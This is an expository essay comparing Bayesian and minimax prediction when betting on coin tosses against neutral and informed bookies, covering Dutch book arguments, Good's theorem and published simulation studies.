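# Bayesian versus minimax prediction against a semi-adversarial bookie

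## The setting of bets, posterior prices and minimax rules

Bayesian and minimax prediction are two methods of choosing an action when a quantity is uncertain. A Bayesian predictor assigns probabilities to everything she does not know, revises them as data come in, and takes the action with the best average result under those probabilities. A minimax predictor takes the action whose worst possible result is least bad. Which method earns more depends a good deal on who chooses the bets.

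Suppose a friend tosses a fair coin, peeks at the result, and then offers a bettor an even bet in which the friend chooses which side to back. The bettor hasn't seen the result, so 50% for heads is still a reasonable belief. But it is a bad price for betting with this friend, who will back only the side that came up, so she will lose if she accepts.

### The coin and the ticket

The running example is a coin that lands heads with a fixed probability θ, which the predictor does not know. She has watched n past tosses, h of them heads. A bookie now offers to buy or sell tickets on the next toss at a price r each. A ticket pays 1 if the coin lands heads and 0 otherwise. The stakes are small enough to treat her utility as linear in money.

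If the predictor buys at price r, she gains 1 − r with probability θ and loses r with probability 1 − θ, so her average gain is θ(1 − r) − (1 − θ)r = θ − r. Her average gain from selling is r − θ, and abstaining yields 0. If she knew θ, she would buy when r < θ and sell when r > θ.

Since she does not know θ, the Bayesian starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the values θ might have. The simplest choice here is the uniform prior, which treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Bayes's rule then multiplies the prior by the probability of the observed tosses, θ^h(1 − θ)^(n − h), and rescales the product so that it totals 1. The result is the posterior, her distribution over θ after the data. Her probability of heads on the next toss is the average of θ under the posterior. This is the posterior price, m, the price at which she thinks a ticket fair. For whole numbers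 a and b, the integral of θ^a(1 − θ)^b from 0 to 1 equals a!b!/(a + b + 1)!, and dividing the integral for h + 1 heads by the one for h heads leaves

m = (h + 1)/(n + 2).

With 5 heads in 8 tosses, m = 6/10 = 0.6, a little closer to one half than the observed fraction of 0.625. With no tosses, the formula gives 1/2.

A coin with 599 heads in 998 tosses also has a posterior price of exactly 0.6. The predictor knows far more about that coin, since the standard deviation of her posterior is about 0.015, compared with 0.15 after 8 tosses. But the value she places on a single ticket depends only on the mean of her posterior, so she values the two tickets equally.

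A posterior bettor is a Bayesian who buys any ticket priced below m, sells any priced above m, and learns nothing from the offer itself. She is based on the agent that the probabilist Bruno de Finetti used to give subjective probability a meaning. *Bruno de Finetti and Imprecision* (Vicig and Seidenfeld, 2011) explains that this agent must name one price for an event, then bet on the event at any lower price and against it at any higher price. De Finetti and Leonard Savage conceded in 1962 that nobody accepts all the bets this requires, but they defended the agent as an idealization. In 1961 the statistician Cedric Smith had proposed a looser scheme, in which the agent names a lower price for buying and an upper price for selling, and may abstain in between.

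### Expected loss, minimax loss and minimax regret

Loss is gain with the sign reversed. The expected loss of an action at a given θ is its average loss over the next toss, which is r − θ for buying and 0 for abstaining. The posterior bettor also averages this expected loss over her posterior for θ, but the minimax rules do not.

Suppose the bookie offers to sell a ticket at r = 0.5. The predictor may buy it or abstain, and she knows only that θ is either 0.4 or 0.7.

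| Action | Expected loss, θ = 0.4 | Expected loss, θ = 0.7 | Worst expected loss | Regret, θ = 0.4 | Regret, θ = 0.7 | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Abstain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The minimax loss rule selects the action with the smallest worst-case expected loss. Buying can lose 0.1 on average, while abstaining never loses anything, so the rule selects abstaining.

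Minimax regret instead picks the action with the smallest worst-case regret. An action's regret at a given θ is its expected loss minus the lowest expected loss available at that θ. Abstaining when θ is 0.7 loses no money, but it forgoes an expected gain of 0.2, so its regret is 0.2. Buying when θ is 0.4 has a regret of only 0.1, so buying is the minimax regret choice here.

So the two rules disagree on the same table, and "minimax" is ambiguous unless we say which rule we mean. A Bayesian would also need the probability p that θ is 0.7. Her expected gain from buying is positive when 0.7p + 0.4(1 − p) exceeds 0.5, that is, when p is above one third.

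Regret also depends on the menu. If the predictor may sell at 0.5 as well, the best action at θ = 0.4 becomes selling, the regret of buying there rises to 0.2, and buying and abstaining tie. The verdict of minimax loss does not change, since selling can lose 0.2 on average. (All of this assumes that she picks one action outright and does not leave the choice to chance.)

### What the Dutch book theorem covers

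The best-known argument for Bayesian prices concerns a different danger, the Dutch book, which is a set of bets that each look fair to the person accepting them but together lose money however things turn out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the standard form. Suppose a predictor pays 0.6 for a ticket worth 1 if a coin lands heads and 0.5 for a ticket worth 1 if it lands tails. She has paid 1.10 for a pair that returns exactly 1, so she loses 0.10 whichever way the coin lands. The Dutch book theorem is that such a set of bets exists whenever prices violate the probability axioms, and its converse is that none exists when prices obey them.

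Eaton and Freedman's *Dutch book against some ‘objective’ priors* (2004) briefly explains why a gambler cannot make a Dutch book against a Bayesian bookie. The bookie has a prior π, posts odds of π(A)/(1 − π(A)) on each event A, and must accept any bet at those odds. (In the coin example the roles are reversed, so the predictor holds the prices and the bookie chooses the bets.) Every combination of bets at these odds has an expected payoff of 0 under π. A Dutch book would pay the gambler a positive amount in every possible outcome, so its expected payoff would be positive, which is a contradiction. De Finetti showed conversely that a gambler can make a Dutch book against any bookie whose odds don't match any prior.

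The proof uses an expectation under the Bayesian's own π and does not involve the true θ. Suppose the predictor has m = 0.6 after seeing 5 heads in 8 tosses, the coin is in fact fair, and the bookie sells her a ticket for 0.59 that pays 1 on heads. She expects to gain 0.01 under π, but her average loss is 0.09 because the coin is fair. If she does this with a hundred separate fair coins, all with the same misleading record, her expected total loss is 9. She loses money about 96 times in 100 and makes money about 3 times in 100. This is not a Dutch book, because she would finish 41 ahead if all hundred coins landed heads, and the theorem does not address it.

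A stronger version of the theorem, which Eaton and Freedman take from a 1969 paper by Freedman and Roger Purves, comes closer to the bookie's situation. A master of ceremonies picks θ and draws a pair (x, z) from the corresponding distribution. Everyone sees x, the statistician announces probabilities for z, and the gambler bets on z at those probabilities. In the coin example, x is the record of past tosses and z is the next one. This version concerns expected losses rather than the actual losses in de Finetti's result, so a Dutch book here is a betting system whose expected payoff is positive for every θ, even if it loses on particular tosses.

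The posterior bettor with a uniform prior survives this test as well. Let the bookie buy b(x) tickets at price m after seeing the record x, with negative numbers for sales. Averaged over the uniform prior, her expected gain is 0 whatever the function b, so it cannot be positive for every θ. (The prior does have to be a proper one, with total probability 1. Eaton and Freedman's main result is that a prior of infinite total mass, which Harold Jeffreys recommended for the covariance matrix of a multivariate normal distribution, does expose its user to a Dutch book.)

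The gambler's bets may depend on x but not on θ, and the result depends on this restriction. A bookie who knows θ can buy a ticket when θ is above m and sell one when θ is below m, so her expected gain per ticket is the distance between θ and m. After 8 tosses, m is one of 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9, depending on the record, and no θ equals m for every record it might produce. Her expected gain is therefore positive for every θ, which the theorem rules out for a gambler who has seen only x.

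Vovk (2024), in *The diachronic Bayesian*, distinguishes coherence from agreement with reality. He too treats a forecaster's probabilities as ticket prices at which the forecaster will both buy and sell. Coherence means that no opponent can guarantee a gain by trading at those prices. Agreement with reality is a stronger requirement. An opponent called Sceptic starts with one unit of capital and must never go into debt, and if Sceptic still becomes rich, the prices disagree with reality. Vovk also proves that coherence places little constraint on forecasts over time. For any sequence of outcomes and any sequence of forecasts that give every possibility a positive probability, there is a probability model, with outside information arriving along the way, under which a coherent forecaster might have made those forecasts. Avoiding Dutch books is a virtue, but a predictor who does so can still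 steadily lose money to an opponent.

### Who is on the other side

The statistician Andrew Gelman has a blunter complaint about Dutch book arguments, which the philosopher Deborah Mayo took up in *Betting, Bookies and Bayes* (2012): "a bet is a game not a decision". A bet needs two players, one of whom has to offer it. In the discussion below Mayo's post, a reader asked why the second player could not be Nature. David Rohde replied that Nature will not normally try to turn anyone into a money pump. Gelman answered that he had bet against people but never against Nature.

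The exchange is brief and informal, but I think the point behind it is right.

The Dutch book theorem takes the offers as given, so it does not explain how they came to be made.

De Finetti came to share the worry. According to Berkovitz's *On de Finetti’s instrumentalist philosophy of probability*, de Finetti's later writings treat betting with a bookie as a game-like situation in which either party may exploit a difference in information, competence or shrewdness. He preferred to measure beliefs with a penalty. The predictor reports a number d for heads and receives a penalty of (1 − d)² if heads comes up and d² if it does not. If her real probability is p, her expected penalty is p(1 − d)² + (1 − p)d², which is smallest at d = p, so she does best to report her real probability, and no bookie is needed. This solves the problem of measuring beliefs but does not help a predictor who has to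 trade with a bookie anyway.

Wolfgang Schwarz's *Spelling out a Dutch Book argument* points out that even an agent who always maximizes expected utility may refuse to pay a price equal to her earlier probability for a bet, because being offered the bet may change that probability. The posterior bettor is defined as someone whose probabilities never change in response to an offer, whereas a strategic Bayesian also updates on the fact that this bookie made this offer.

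What the predictor should do therefore depends on what the bookie knows and controls:

| Bookie | What she knows | What she controls |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Perhaps a great deal, but her offers do not depend on the outcome or on the predictor's errors | The offers, by a routine or by chance |
| Semi-adversarial | Often more than the predictor, for instance θ itself, but she does not foresee the predictor's choice | The offers, or the odds within known bounds |
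| Fully adversarial | The predictor's choice as well | The offers, and in some versions the outcome, which she sets after seeing the choice |

The peeking friend is semi-adversarial because they know how the coin landed and pick the bet accordingly, but cannot turn the coin over once the bettor has answered.

"Semi-adversarial" has no fixed meaning in the literature, and related terms describe different intermediate settings. Rakhlin and Sridharan propose one for predicting sequences in *On Semi-Probabilistic Universal Prediction*. The "stochastically constrained adversarial setting" in *Beating Stochastic and Adversarial Semi-bandits Optimally and Simultaneously* (2019) lets the environment behave freely as long as one action stays better on average than every other by a fixed margin. The "semi-adaptive adversary" in *Online Optimization with Predictions and Non-convex Losses* (2019) receives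 information during the game, which can make it stronger than an opponent who plans everything in advance, unless the learner's algorithm is deterministic. Here the term means only that the bookie wants to win, chooses the offers or the bounded odds, and does not foresee the predictor's choice, as the table specifies.

In *When Ignorance is Bliss*, Peter Grünwald and Joseph Halpern similarly find that when an agent has partial information about how an observation bears on the quantity she wants to predict, the right decision depends on the kind of bookie she imagines playing against. They judge decisions by the minimax standard, which they grant may not be the most appropriate one.

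## When following the posterior pays against a neutral bookie

Suppose the bookie draws a new price uniformly between 0 and 1 before every toss, and will buy or sell one ticket at that price. The posterior bettor does well against this neutral bookie, making money even with a rather poor estimate of θ.

### The gain per ticket

The posterior bettor buys at every price below m, where her average gain is θ − r, and sells at every price above m, where it is r − θ. Averaging over the prices gives

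∫₀^m (θ − r) dr + ∫_m^1 (r − θ) dr = 1/2 − θ + 2θm − m²,

and completing the square turns this into

expected gain = 1/2 − θ(1 − θ) − (m − θ)².

The part without m, 1/2 − θ(1 − θ), is what a bettor who knew θ would earn. It equals the average distance between the price and θ, and it runs from 0.25 for a fair coin to 0.5 for a coin that always lands the same way.

The remaining term, (m − θ)², is the cost of her error. She takes the wrong side only when the price falls between θ and m, which happens with probability |m − θ|. These prices lie on average |m − θ|/2 from θ. At each one, she loses the price's distance from θ when she could have gained it, so the error costs her twice that distance. Multiplying the probability by the average cost gives (m − θ)². This is her regret, so betting against this bookie is the same problem as estimating θ under squared error.

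The predictor with m = 0.6 earns an average of 0.25 − 0.01 = 0.24 per ticket against the neutral bookie when the coin is fair. With the same coin, she lost an average of 0.09 per ticket to the bookie who kept selling to her at 0.59.

Much of this profit comes from the random prices rather than her skill. A bettor who ignores the record and always uses 1/2 in place of m earns 0.25 per ticket whatever θ is, because she buys half the time at an average price of 0.25 and sells half the time at an average price of 0.75. A bettor who uses the record earns more than this only if it brings m closer to θ than 1/2 is.

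She can still lose on average if her error is large enough. If the coin never lands heads (θ = 0), her expected gain at posterior price m is 1/2 − m², which is negative once m exceeds 1/√2, or about 0.71. This threshold rises to about 0.74 when θ = 0.1 and 0.84 when θ = 0.3, and with a fair coin no value of m gives an expected loss. The thresholds for coins that favour heads are mirror images of these, so a predictor whose posterior price lies between 0.29 and 0.71 cannot lose to this bookie on average, whatever the coin.

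With the uniform prior, a predictor needs bad luck to arrive at such a bad price. If θ = 0.1 and she has seen two tosses, both heads, then m = 0.75 and she loses a little over 0.01 per ticket, but two heads in two tosses has a probability of only 0.01. A confident and mistaken prior makes a bad price much more likely. Statisticians often use the Beta(a, b) family of priors here, whose density is proportional to θ^(a − 1)(1 − θ)^(b − 1). The uniform prior is Beta(1, 1). The posterior price is (h + a)/(n + a + b), as if she had already seen a heads and b tails before the first toss. A predictor with a Beta(100, 1) prior starts at m = 0.99, and if the coin never lands heads, she has to watch 41 tails before her price falls below 0.707.

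### Prices that are right on average

Uniform prices average 1/2, which is far too high for a coin that never lands heads. A more competent bookie would set her price at r = θ + e, where the price error e averages zero for each θ. The predictor's error is d = m − θ. If e and d are independent given θ, the bookie cannot make an expected profit, however mistaken the predictor is.

The proof compares the predictor with a bettor who always buys or always sells. Suppose m is too high, so d is positive. A bettor who bought a ticket at every price would break even on average, because the price errors average zero. The predictor differs from this bettor only at prices above m, where she sells. Those prices are also above θ, so each sale earns e where a purchase would have lost e. Her expected gain is therefore twice the average of e, with e counted as zero at all other prices, and this can't be negative.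 If m is too low, compare her with a bettor who sells at every price. She differs from that bettor only at prices below m, which are all below θ, so buying is profitable there. Her expected gain is therefore at least zero for every fixed d, and since e is independent of d, it is also at least zero when averaged over d.

For example, let the bookie's prices spread evenly within 0.05 of θ. A predictor with no error earns 0.025 per ticket. With an error of 0.02 she earns 0.021, and with an error of 0.05 or more she breaks even, because she then takes the same side at every price. A sharper bookie leaves less to win, but she doesn't turn the predictor's ignorance into a profit for herself. This holds even if the bookie knows θ exactly and adds the noise on purpose. (The predictor could do better still by learning from the price, which in this case is good evidence about θ, but the posterior bettor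 ignores it.)

The predictor can lose if either condition fails. The uniform prices broke the condition that both errors average zero, which is how a predictor with m above 0.71 could lose. She can also lose when both errors average zero but are not independent. Suppose θ is 0.5 and her price is 0.7 or 0.3 with equal chance, depending on the record she happens to see. If the bookie sets the price at 0.6 whenever hers is 0.7, and at 0.4 whenever hers is 0.3, she buys at 0.6 or sells at 0.4 and loses 0.1 on average each time.

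This can happen without the bookie intending it, for example if she watched the same misleading tosses and drew a more cautious conclusion. By Freedman and Purves's result, such a bookie must lose at other values of θ, unlike one who knows θ and selects her offers.

### Two estimators after sixteen tosses

Regret against the random-price bookie is squared error, so the predictor can use estimation theory. For example, if she has seen 16 tosses, we can compare two rules for turning h heads into a price.

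The uniform-prior Bayesian uses (h + 1)/18. Her average error for a given θ is (16θ + 1)/18 − θ = (1 − 2θ)/18, and the variance of her price is 16θ(1 − θ)/324. The average squared error is the square of the average error plus the variance, so it is

[(1 − 2θ)² + 16θ(1 − θ)]/324 = [1 + 12θ(1 − θ)]/324.

This is 1/324 at θ = 0 and rises to 4/324 (0.0123) at θ = 1/2. Its average over the uniform prior is 3/324 (0.0093).

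The classical minimax estimator for 16 tosses is (h + 2)/20. Its average error is (2 − 4θ)/20 and its variance is 16θ(1 − θ)/400, so its average squared error is

[4(1 − 2θ)² + 16θ(1 − θ)]/400 = 4/400 = 0.01.

The θ terms cancel, so the minimax estimator's error is the same for every coin. The uniform-prior Bayesian does better than the minimax estimator when θ is below about 0.25 or above about 0.75, and worse in between.

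The minimax estimator is itself Bayesian. Under the Beta(2, 2) prior, whose density 6θ(1 − θ) peaks at 1/2, the posterior price after 16 tosses is (h + 2)/(16 + 4), which is exactly the minimax estimator. This also proves that the estimator is minimax. No estimator has a smaller average squared error under a prior than that prior's posterior mean, so none averages less than 0.01 under Beta(2, 2). An estimator with a worst case below 0.01 would average less than 0.01 under every prior, so no such estimator exists.

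So both predictors bet according to their posteriors here, and they disagree only about the prior. The minimax prior for n tosses is Beta(√n/2, √n/2), which gives Beta(5, 5) for 100 tosses. At n = 4 it is the uniform prior, and the two rules coincide. The minimax prior is strange to hold as a belief, because someone's opinion about a coin shouldn't depend on how many tosses she plans to watch.

The table compares expected gains per ticket, averaged over the price and over the record of 16 tosses.

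| Coin | Knows θ | Uniform prior, (h + 1)/18 | Minimax estimator, (h + 2)/20 | Always uses 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0 | 0.500 | 0.497 | 0.490 | 0.250 |
| θ = 0.1 | 0.410 | 0.404 | 0.400 | 0.250 |
| θ = 0.3 | 0.290 | 0.279 | 0.280 | 0.250 |
| θ = 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.238 | 0.240 | 0.250 |
| Average over uniform θ | 0.333 | 0.324 | 0.323 | 0.250 |

Against a neutral bookie, it hardly matters which of the two estimators she uses. They always differ by less than 0.01 per ticket, and the Bayesian is ahead by less than 0.001 on average over uniform θ.

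The estimator (h + 2)/20 minimizes the worst-case regret. If the predictor instead wants the smallest worst-case expected loss, and chooses her rule before she sees the price, she should use 1/2, as in the last column, and throw the record away. That guarantees her 0.25, and no rule can guarantee more, because 0.25 is the most anyone can earn on a fair coin. This caution is expensive if the coin is far from fair. (A minimax bettor who judges each offer after seeing its price, and knows only a range for θ, will often abstain.)

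### Good's theorem and the value of free tosses

The uniform-prior Bayesian expects to do better the more tosses she has seen. Averaged over her prior, her squared error after n tosses is 1/(6(n + 2)), so before seeing any of them she expects to earn

1/3 − 1/(6(n + 2))

per ticket. This is 0.25 with no tosses, 0.278 with one and 0.324 with 16. It always rises with n.

This is an instance of a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. By the agent's own probabilities, deciding after receiving free information is worth at least as much, on average, as deciding without it.

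A single offer shows how the proof works. The bookie will buy or sell at 0.6, and the predictor has seen no tosses, so m = 0.5. If she must act now, she sells and expects to gain 0.1. Suppose she can watch one toss first. If it lands heads, m rises to 2/3 and she buys, expecting to gain 0.067. If it lands tails, m falls to 1/3 and she sells, expecting to gain 0.267. She considers the two results equally likely, so she expects to gain 0.167 if she watches first, compared with 0.1 if she doesn't.

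If she acts now, she must choose one action for both results. Selling would lose 0.067 after heads and gain 0.267 after tails, which again averages 0.1. If she watches first, she can choose the best action for each result. In general, the value of waiting is the average of the best payoffs for each result, which is never smaller than the best average payoff from acting now. The information is worthless only if one action would be best whatever she learned.

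In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz sets out this proof step by step and lists its assumptions. The agent must update by Bayes's rule and then maximize expected utility. The information must also not change the value of any action in any given state of the world. For the predictor, this means the bookie must offer the same tickets at the same prices whether or not she has looked, and whatever she has seen.

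Schwarz gives four cases in which the conclusion fails. In one, a reader must choose between a crime novel and a biography, and a free plot summary would spoil the novel, though nobody is playing against the reader. In two others, someone has set the payoffs based on a prediction of the agent's behavior.

In one of these, an agent chooses between a black box and a white box, and can first look outside to see whether it is raining, though the weather has no bearing on what the boxes contain. A reliable predictor has put 1 dollar in the black box if it foresaw that she would look, and 2 dollars in the white box if it foresaw that she would not. She thinks the two predictions equally likely. If she doesn't look, she will take the white box, which she values at 1 dollar. If she looks, she will become confident that the predictor foresaw it and take the black box, which, before looking, she values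 at only 50 cents. Under causal decision theory, which judges an act by what it causes, she should therefore not look.

In the other, a psychologist has predicted which box the agent would take without evidence favouring either, and has put 1 dollar in it. The agent can expect to collect the dollar if she chooses without further evidence. If she received a note saying which box holds the dollar, and thought it 90% reliable, she would follow it and her expected payoff would fall to 90 cents.

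A bookie can easily create a case like this. Suppose she offers random prices to anyone who has not studied the coin, and a price of exactly θ to anyone who has. Sixteen free tosses would normally raise the predictor's expected gain from 0.25 to 0.324. With this bookie they reduce it to zero, so the predictor should decline them.

The other limit is that "expected" means expected under her own prior. If the coin is fair, a uniform-prior predictor earns on average 0.25 per ticket with no tosses and 0.238 after 16. She loses money by using the tosses because her starting price happened to be right, and they could only move her away from it. Good's theorem gives her a reason to look at the tosses, given her beliefs, but it doesn't guarantee that looking will help with the actual coin.

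### What happened in simulations

Two groups of researchers have simulated this game. The earlier simulation is in Kyburg and Teng's *Choosing Among Interpretations of Probability* (2013), first presented at a conference in 1999. They drew a new random ticket price before each toss, and each player could buy or sell at that price, or hold. The Bayesian player started from a beta prior. A second player computed a confidence interval for θ, a range built by a method that captures the true value in a stated share of cases. This player bought when the price was below the interval, sold when it was above and held when it was inside. A third player, Sample, used the observed fraction of heads as her price.

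The Bayesian can bet from the start, but the interval bettor has to see some tosses first. To make the comparison fairer, Kyburg and Teng limited the number of bets. The table shows the profit per allowed bet over runs of 20 tosses, with a uniform prior and 90% confidence, averaged over coins with θ = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9.

| Bets allowed in 20 tosses | Bayesian | Interval bettor |
|---|---|---|
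| 2 | 0.312 | 0.534 |
| 6 | 0.325 | 0.480 |
| 10 | 0.319 | 0.393 |
| 14 | 0.314 | 0.296 |
| 20 | 0.304 | 0.207 |

Kyburg and Teng concluded that confidence methods can outperform Bayesian ones in the short run. I think the table mostly shows the effect of rationing bets. They had the Bayesian use her bets on the last tosses of the run, whatever the prices were, while the interval bettor waited until a price fell outside her interval. When bets are scarce, a bettor does better by saving them for extreme prices, which the Bayesian was not allowed to do.

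A bettor can beat the Bayesian without learning anything about the coin. Suppose she has two bets, buys only at prices below 0.1 and sells only at prices above 0.9. Each bet earns 0.45 on average whatever θ is, and in 20 tosses she will usually find two such prices, so she makes about 0.43 per allowed bet, compared with the Bayesian's 0.312. A Bayesian who maximized her expected total would also wait for good prices.

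When players can bet on all 20 tosses and don't have to save bets, the order reverses and the Bayesian does better than the interval bettor. The Bayesian makes 0.304, close to the 0.308 that the gain formula gives for this set-up. The interval bettor makes 0.207, less than the 0.25 that a player would make by always using 1/2. Kyburg and Teng remark that every player made a profit, so all the methods "have the right idea", but a profit is weak evidence of that when prices are random.

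The other results are consistent with this. In runs of 20 tosses with 10 bets, a bettor using the uniform prior earned 0.319, while one using a Beta(11, 1) prior, which favours heads, earned 0.264 averaged over the five coins. The interval bettor's profit fell from 0.408 at 50% confidence to 0.321 at 99%, because a wider interval leaves fewer acceptable prices.

Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis (2021), in *A Battle in the Statistics Wars*, repeated the comparison on a much larger scale and without rationing. In each game, the players saw nine tosses in one series, or four in another, and were then offered one bet on the next toss, either a ticket on heads at a random price t between 0 and 1 dollar, or a ticket on tails at 1 − t. They remembered everything from earlier games. The researchers ran 1,000 simulations, each 1,000 games long, for each setting and each of the same five coins.

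(The payoff table in the paper does not match this description. It has a winning bet on heads pay t and a losing one cost t, and at those stakes no bet on a fair coin could make an average profit. The players nevertheless made about 0.25 per game on the fair coin, which is what ordinary tickets would yield, so the simulation probably used ordinary tickets.)

There were four players. The Bayesian had a uniform, a Beta(100, 1) or a Beta(1, 100) prior. The interval bettor used 50%, 95% or 99% confidence. A player based on the philosopher Jon Williamson's version of Bayesianism computed the same interval and adopted the price in it closest to 1/2, so an interval from 0.1 to 0.4 gave a price of 0.4. Sample again used the observed fraction, and the researchers treated her as the benchmark that any serious method ought to match.

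The differences show up mainly in the early games. These are the average profits per game over the first ten games of the four-toss series, with margins of error of about 0.01.

| Player | θ = 0.1 | θ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 0.403 | 0.238 |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.401 | 0.245 |
| Bayesian, Beta(100, 1) | −0.116 | 0.093 |
| Bayesian, Beta(1, 100) | 0.404 | 0.093 |
| Interval bettor, 50% | 0.395 | 0.228 |
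| Interval bettor, 95% | 0.364 | 0.195 |
| Interval bettor, 99% | 0.344 | 0.169 |
| Williamson's method, 50% | 0.388 | 0.247 |
| Williamson's method, 95% | 0.345 | 0.257 |
| Williamson's method, 99% | 0.325 | 0.258 |

Across the two coins, the Bayesian with a uniform prior did about as well as any other bettor, and the other methods did nearly as well when set to a low confidence level. Radzvilas and colleagues found no systematic difference between this Bayesian and the interval bettor with a low confidence level.

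The only average losses in the table came from a badly mistaken prior. A bettor with a Beta(100, 1) prior, facing a coin with θ = 0.1, lost 0.116 per game over these ten games, close to the loss of about 0.107 that the gain formula predicts. She recovered slowly and averaged a gain of 0.395 per game over all 1,000 games, while every other player averaged at least 0.408.

The researchers were surprised that a prior biased in the right direction brought no detectable advantage. By the formula, even a bettor who knew that θ was 0.1 could average only 0.41. The uniform-prior Bayesian already averaged 0.401, so a better prior could add only about 0.009, while a prior biased in the wrong direction could lose much more.

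High confidence levels hurt the interval bettor for the reason Kyburg and Teng had noticed. In this version, she chose at random among buying, selling and holding when the price fell inside her interval. Buying and selling with equal probability gains nothing on average, so she earned the same as if she had abstained. This also explains why her profits barely changed when Radzvilas and colleagues fined her enough for holding to make her bet every time, a result they found surprising. The fine made her replace holding with a random choice between buying and selling, which also earns nothing on average.

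At high confidence, Williamson's method keeps the price near 1/2 until there is strong evidence against that value. This is ideal for a fair coin, and the method earned the maximum of 0.25 to within the margin of error. For a coin with θ = 0.1, it adjusted slowly and earned up to 0.08 less per game than the uniform prior.

Radzvilas and colleagues suggest that the interval bettor's lead in the earlier study may have come partly from random error, since there were only 100 runs per setting, and partly from comparing players who placed different numbers of bets. Random error can't account for the largest gaps. The profit on one bet has a standard deviation of about 0.5, so the Bayesian's average in the two-bet row, which rests on 1,000 bets, has a standard error of about 0.016, while the gap in that row is 0.22. The rationing of bets explains the gap much better. Once every player may bet on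 every toss, a uniform-prior Bayesian does at least as well in both studies as an interval bettor with a high confidence level.

The bookie is neutral in both studies, in that it could not use a player's price to decide which side of the ticket to offer her. Kyburg and Teng posted a random price and offered to buy or sell any number of tickets at that price. Radzvilas and colleagues generated all the tosses and prices with separate programs before running the players, so the prices could not depend on anyone's beliefs. They describe the earlier game as one against Nature, and that description fits their own game too.

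## How an informed bookie profits by choosing which bets to offer

Now suppose the bookie knows both θ and m and uses them to choose which bets to offer. The posterior bettor then loses on average whenever m differs from θ, even though the bettor can decline any bet.

### How the exploit works

If θ is below m, the bookie offers to sell the posterior bettor a ticket at a price slightly below m. If θ is above m, she offers to buy one at a price slightly above m. The bettor accepts in both cases.

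Let ε be the small distance between the price and m. The predictor expects to gain ε. Her true expected gain is

ε − |m − θ|,

which is negative whenever her error is larger than ε.

For example, take m = 0.6 and ε = 0.01. With a fair coin, the predictor loses an average of 0.09, as in the earlier example. If θ = 0.8, the bookie buys at 0.61 and the predictor loses an average of 0.19. If θ is between 0.59 and 0.61, the bookie makes no offer. The predictor will trade for any positive ε, so the bookie can make ε as small as she likes, and the average loss per ticket is then about |m − θ|. The predictor's prices are still coherent, and she might win any one of these bets.

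The bookie can profit even when she offers both sides of the bet, because she can control which side the posterior bettor takes by setting the price just above or just below m. If she offers to buy or sell at 0.61 when m = 0.6 and θ = 0.8, the bettor will sell, which is the losing side. A rule that forced the bookie to trade in both directions would not protect this bettor.

### A fresh coin every time

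Suppose the bookie brings a new coin for each bet, with θ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the predictor sees no tosses of it. Her uniform prior is exactly right for these coins, and m = 1/2 every time. Her mean loss per ticket is the average distance between θ and 1/2:

∫₀¹ |θ − 1/2| dθ = 1/4.

The tickets she buys all come from coins with θ below 1/2. These coins land heads a quarter of the time on average, and she pays a half for each ticket. The tickets she sells pay out three quarters of the time, and she receives a half for each. So she wins one bet in four, and after 100 coins she has lost the value of 25 winning tickets on average. The chance that she hasn't lost money by then is less than one in a million.

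This continues forever because she learns nothing from past coins about the next one beyond what her prior already contains, and she doesn't treat the offers as evidence.

She loses less if she can watch some tosses of each new coin before the bookie makes an offer. The table gives her loss averaged over the coins and their toss records.

| Tosses seen of each new coin | Mean loss per ticket |
|---|---|
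| 0 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.198 |
| 2 | 0.168 |
| 8 | 0.102 |
| 100 | 0.031 |

The loss is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tosses, so she has to watch about four times as many tosses to halve it. For any fixed number of tosses per coin, her total loss grows in proportion to the number of coins.

This case also shows the limits of calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if events to which she gives probability p happen about a fraction p of the time. Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, remark that someone who makes bets that look favorable by a calibrated forecaster's probabilities cannot lose money in the long run. The predictor here is perfectly calibrated, since she gives every coin a probability of 1/2 of landing heads and half of them do. Yet she loses a quarter of a ticket each time, even though she takes only bets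 that look favorable. The remark holds if the choice of bets depends only on the forecasts. Here the choice also depends on θ, and her forecast of 1/2 is far too high among the coins on which the bookie sells her tickets.

### One coin, tossed repeatedly

Learning helps much more if the bookie has to keep using the same coin. Suppose the coin is fair, the predictor starts from the uniform prior, and the bookie offers one ticket before each toss. After n tosses with h heads, the predictor's error is

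|m − 1/2| = |2h − n| / (2(n + 2)).

The quantity |2h − n| is the gap between the number of heads and the number of tails. For even n, its average is n times the probability of exactly n/2 heads, and for odd n the average is the same as for n + 1. These averages give her expected loss on every toss.

She loses nothing on the first toss, because her starting price of 1/2 is correct. After one toss m is either 2/3 or 1/3, so she loses 1/6 on the second ticket. She loses an average of 1/8 on the third and about 0.039 on the hundredth. Over the first 100 tosses, her losses total 6.33 tickets.

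| Tosses of the fair coin | Expected total loss | Average per ticket |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.16 | 0.116 |
| 100 | 6.33 | 0.063 |
| 400 | 14.2 | 0.036 |
| 10,000 | 78.0 | 0.008 |

For a large number of tosses N, the total loss is close to 0.8√N − 1.8. The loss per ticket goes to zero as the predictor learns, but the total grows without limit because a finite record always leaves some error in her estimate, and the bookie always knows the direction of that error.

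The square root depends partly on the bookie being able to make ε as small as it likes. If the predictor only trades at prices at least 0.01 better than m, the bookie has no profitable bet to offer once m is within 0.01 of θ, which becomes more common as the record grows. For a single coin, the predictor's expected loss then levels off at about 23 tickets, however long they play. With fresh coins, the same margin only reduces the mean loss from 0.25 to about 0.24.

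The other is the limit of one ticket per toss. The predictor's average error after n tosses is about 0.4/√n. If the bookie may then offer √n tickets and the predictor takes them all, she loses about 0.4 on every toss, so learning no longer reduces her losses. A posterior bettor with linear utility has no reason to refuse the larger quantity, since she expects a small gain on each ticket.

### The harm comes from selection

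The prices alone do not make the predictor lose money. Suppose another bookie also sells at m − 0.01 and buys at m + 0.01, but flips a separate coin to decide which bet to offer. If m = 0.6 and the coin being bet on is fair, the predictor buys at 0.59 half the time, losing an average of 0.09, and sells at 0.61 the other half, gaining an average of 0.11. Overall, she gains 0.01 per ticket on average.

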